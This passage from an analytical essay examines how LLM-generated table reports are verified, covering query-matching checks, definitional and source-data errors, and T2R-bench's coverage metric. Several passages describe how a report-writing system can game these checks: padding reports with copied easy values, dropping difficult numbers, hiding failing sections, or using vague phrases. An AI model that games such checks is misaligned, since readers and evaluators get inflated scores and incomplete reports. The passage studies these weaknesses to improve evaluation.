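Suppose the column in the sales table counts units that left the warehouse, including some that shops haven't sold yet. The sentence "North sold 1,240 units in the second quarter" then reports units shipped as units sold. The verification question asks for units sold, but the answering models all use the only column that seems to fit, so they all answer 1,240. Unlike a match reached by the wrong analysis, this one comes from the calculation everyone expects, and the mistake is in what the number is taken to mean.

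*From Question-First to Analyst-First* (Singh and Sharma, 2026) describes a business reporting system with the same limit. A language model attaches a database query to each figure, and a separate program reruns the query. The system publishes the figure only if the two values differ by at most 1%. Singh and Sharma call this a guard for "arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness".

One of Singh and Sharma's reports calculates the goods and services tax an Indian company owes, which is the tax on its sales minus a credit for tax paid on eligible purchases. If the figure and its query both subtract the tax on all purchases, they match but understate the amount owed. The report template therefore instructs the model to note when the official record of eligible credits is missing. The system published a net figure of about 9.8 million rupees for one client, and Singh and Sharma stress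 that its match with the query is not an audit.

A company can reduce this risk by writing down approved definitions, for example that "units sold" means units delivered to customers minus returns. Some commercial reporting tools already store such definitions, but people have to write them for each company. A question writer with access to these definitions could ask for the right quantity. Even then, a check with a loose tolerance can accept a number that measures the wrong quantity. If a report gives North's sales after returns as 1,240 units when the correct value is 1,228, the error is less than 1%, so the claim would pass at a 1% tolerance.

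Errors in the source data are even harder to detect, because the check uses the same data as the report. "South had 0 returns" matches the table, but the 0 may mean that nobody in South recorded returns. Repeating the query or adding more answering models gives the same 0. To find the error, someone would have to compare the table with another source, such as refund records. An unusual value can be a reason to do so, for example when one region had 12 returns and the other had none.

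### Fewer and easier numbers

"The regions sold 2,190 units in the second quarter, 290 more than in the first" is correct, but it omits the returns and the fact that North contributed 240 of the extra 290 units. A numerical check can't detect these omissions because its questions cover only the numbers in the report. Omissions are common. In the 50 faulty reports that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, missing key points made up 17% of the errors, compared with 22% for numerical errors.

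A check can cause omissions if the system uses it as a filter. Singh and Sharma's system hides every section containing a figure that fails the check and doesn't show the reader an error message. If the hidden section was the only one about returns, the reader never learns that there were returns.

Leaving out difficult numbers also raises the score, as the example of the search-based report writer showed. A system can get a similar effect by adding easy ones. The warehouse report lists the quantities for every delivery, and later lists them again together with the stock levels. These 35 copied values are all correct. Of the nine totals for the two employees and the warehouse as a whole, only one is correct. If a check without errors compared these 44 values one by one and required exact equality, the repetition would have a large effect:

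| Version of the report | Correct values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists and the totals, as written | 36 of 44 | 82% |
| First list and the totals | 15 of 23 | 65% |
| Totals only | 1 of 9 | 11% |

The second list raises the score by 17 points but adds hardly any information. T2R-bench scores whole sentence clusters, so the size of the effect there depends on how the program groups the sentences.

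Models can also drift towards easy claims without being rewarded for it. On older tables, which the models might have seen in training, Onderková and colleagues found relatively complex sentences, such as one counting the television episodes with ratings above 16%. On new tables with the same mix of topics, the models more often wrote simple ones, such as "France is in qualifying group D". The number of incorrect passages fell from 300 to 226, which the researchers attribute partly to the simpler sentences. Gemma 3 wrote simple sentences more often than the other models when it could choose, and it scored higher overall.

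### Comparing the report with key points

T2R-bench tries to catch omissions with its second criterion, information coverage. For each assignment, three language models write a report, and GPT-4o extracts five to ten key points from each one. Annotators then correct, delete and add points until about five remain. To score a new report, a program uses BERTScore to measure the similarity between every key point $k_i$ and every sentence cluster $s_j$. It divides each similarity by the sum of all similarities, which gives $P(k_i, s_j)$, and calculates

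$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} P(k_i,s_j)\,\log\dfrac{P(k_i,s_j)}{P(k_i)\,P(s_j)}}{-\sum_i P(k_i)\log P(k_i)}$$

Here $P(k_i)$ is the sum of the values for one key point, and $P(s_j)$ is the sum for one cluster. The result is 1 if each cluster resembles only one key point, and 0 if every cluster resembles all key points in the same proportions.

A report with only a few easy figures should match fewer key points and so lose coverage. The coverage criterion is therefore a useful counterweight to the numerical score, but BERTScore is barely sensitive to differences between numbers, so "North's sales rose strongly" may count as nearly the same as "North's sales rose 24%". A system could replace difficult numbers with vague phrases, leaving fewer claims to fail the numerical check while losing little coverage.

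The formula also measures how clearly the clusters differ in the key points they resemble, not how many key points the report covers. Suppose there are three key points and two clusters. Each cluster matches a different key point with a similarity of 1, and all other similarities are 0. The third key point is missing from the report, but its $P(k_i)$ is 0, so it drops out of the calculation and the coverage is a perfect 1. If the third key point instead has a similarity of 0.2 to both clusters, the coverage falls to 0.56, which is lower than when the report omits the point completely.

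Real BERTScore values are rarely so far apart. With two key points and two clusters, similarities of 0.9 for the matching pairs and 0.8 for the others give a coverage of only 0.25 out of 100. The 25 models in T2R-bench scored between 25.70 and 45.12 overall, so the benchmark probably rescales the similarities before computing coverage, though the paper doesn't mention this.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would depend on the quality of the key points, and some of the warehouse report's key points are wrong. One states that Li Kaihua's stock fell from 41 pieces to 16. Both numbers are in the table, but they belong to different products, so they don't show a fall. Another describes Wang Jing's stock management as volatile, while a later one calls it relatively stable. A report gets credit for coverage if it repeats these claims, but not if it includes a correct and important finding that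 isn't on the list.

MM-ReportBench adds a novelty score, which separates new findings from paraphrase and should reduce the benefit of repeating table rows. Another simple addition would be to count how many of the numbers in the key points also appear in the report, much as Giannouris and colleagues count the source numbers that a summary keeps. If the key points include 24% and 2,190 units, a report that mentions only the total would score 50%, and vague phrases would no longer help. The numerical check would still have to confirm that each number belongs to the right claim.
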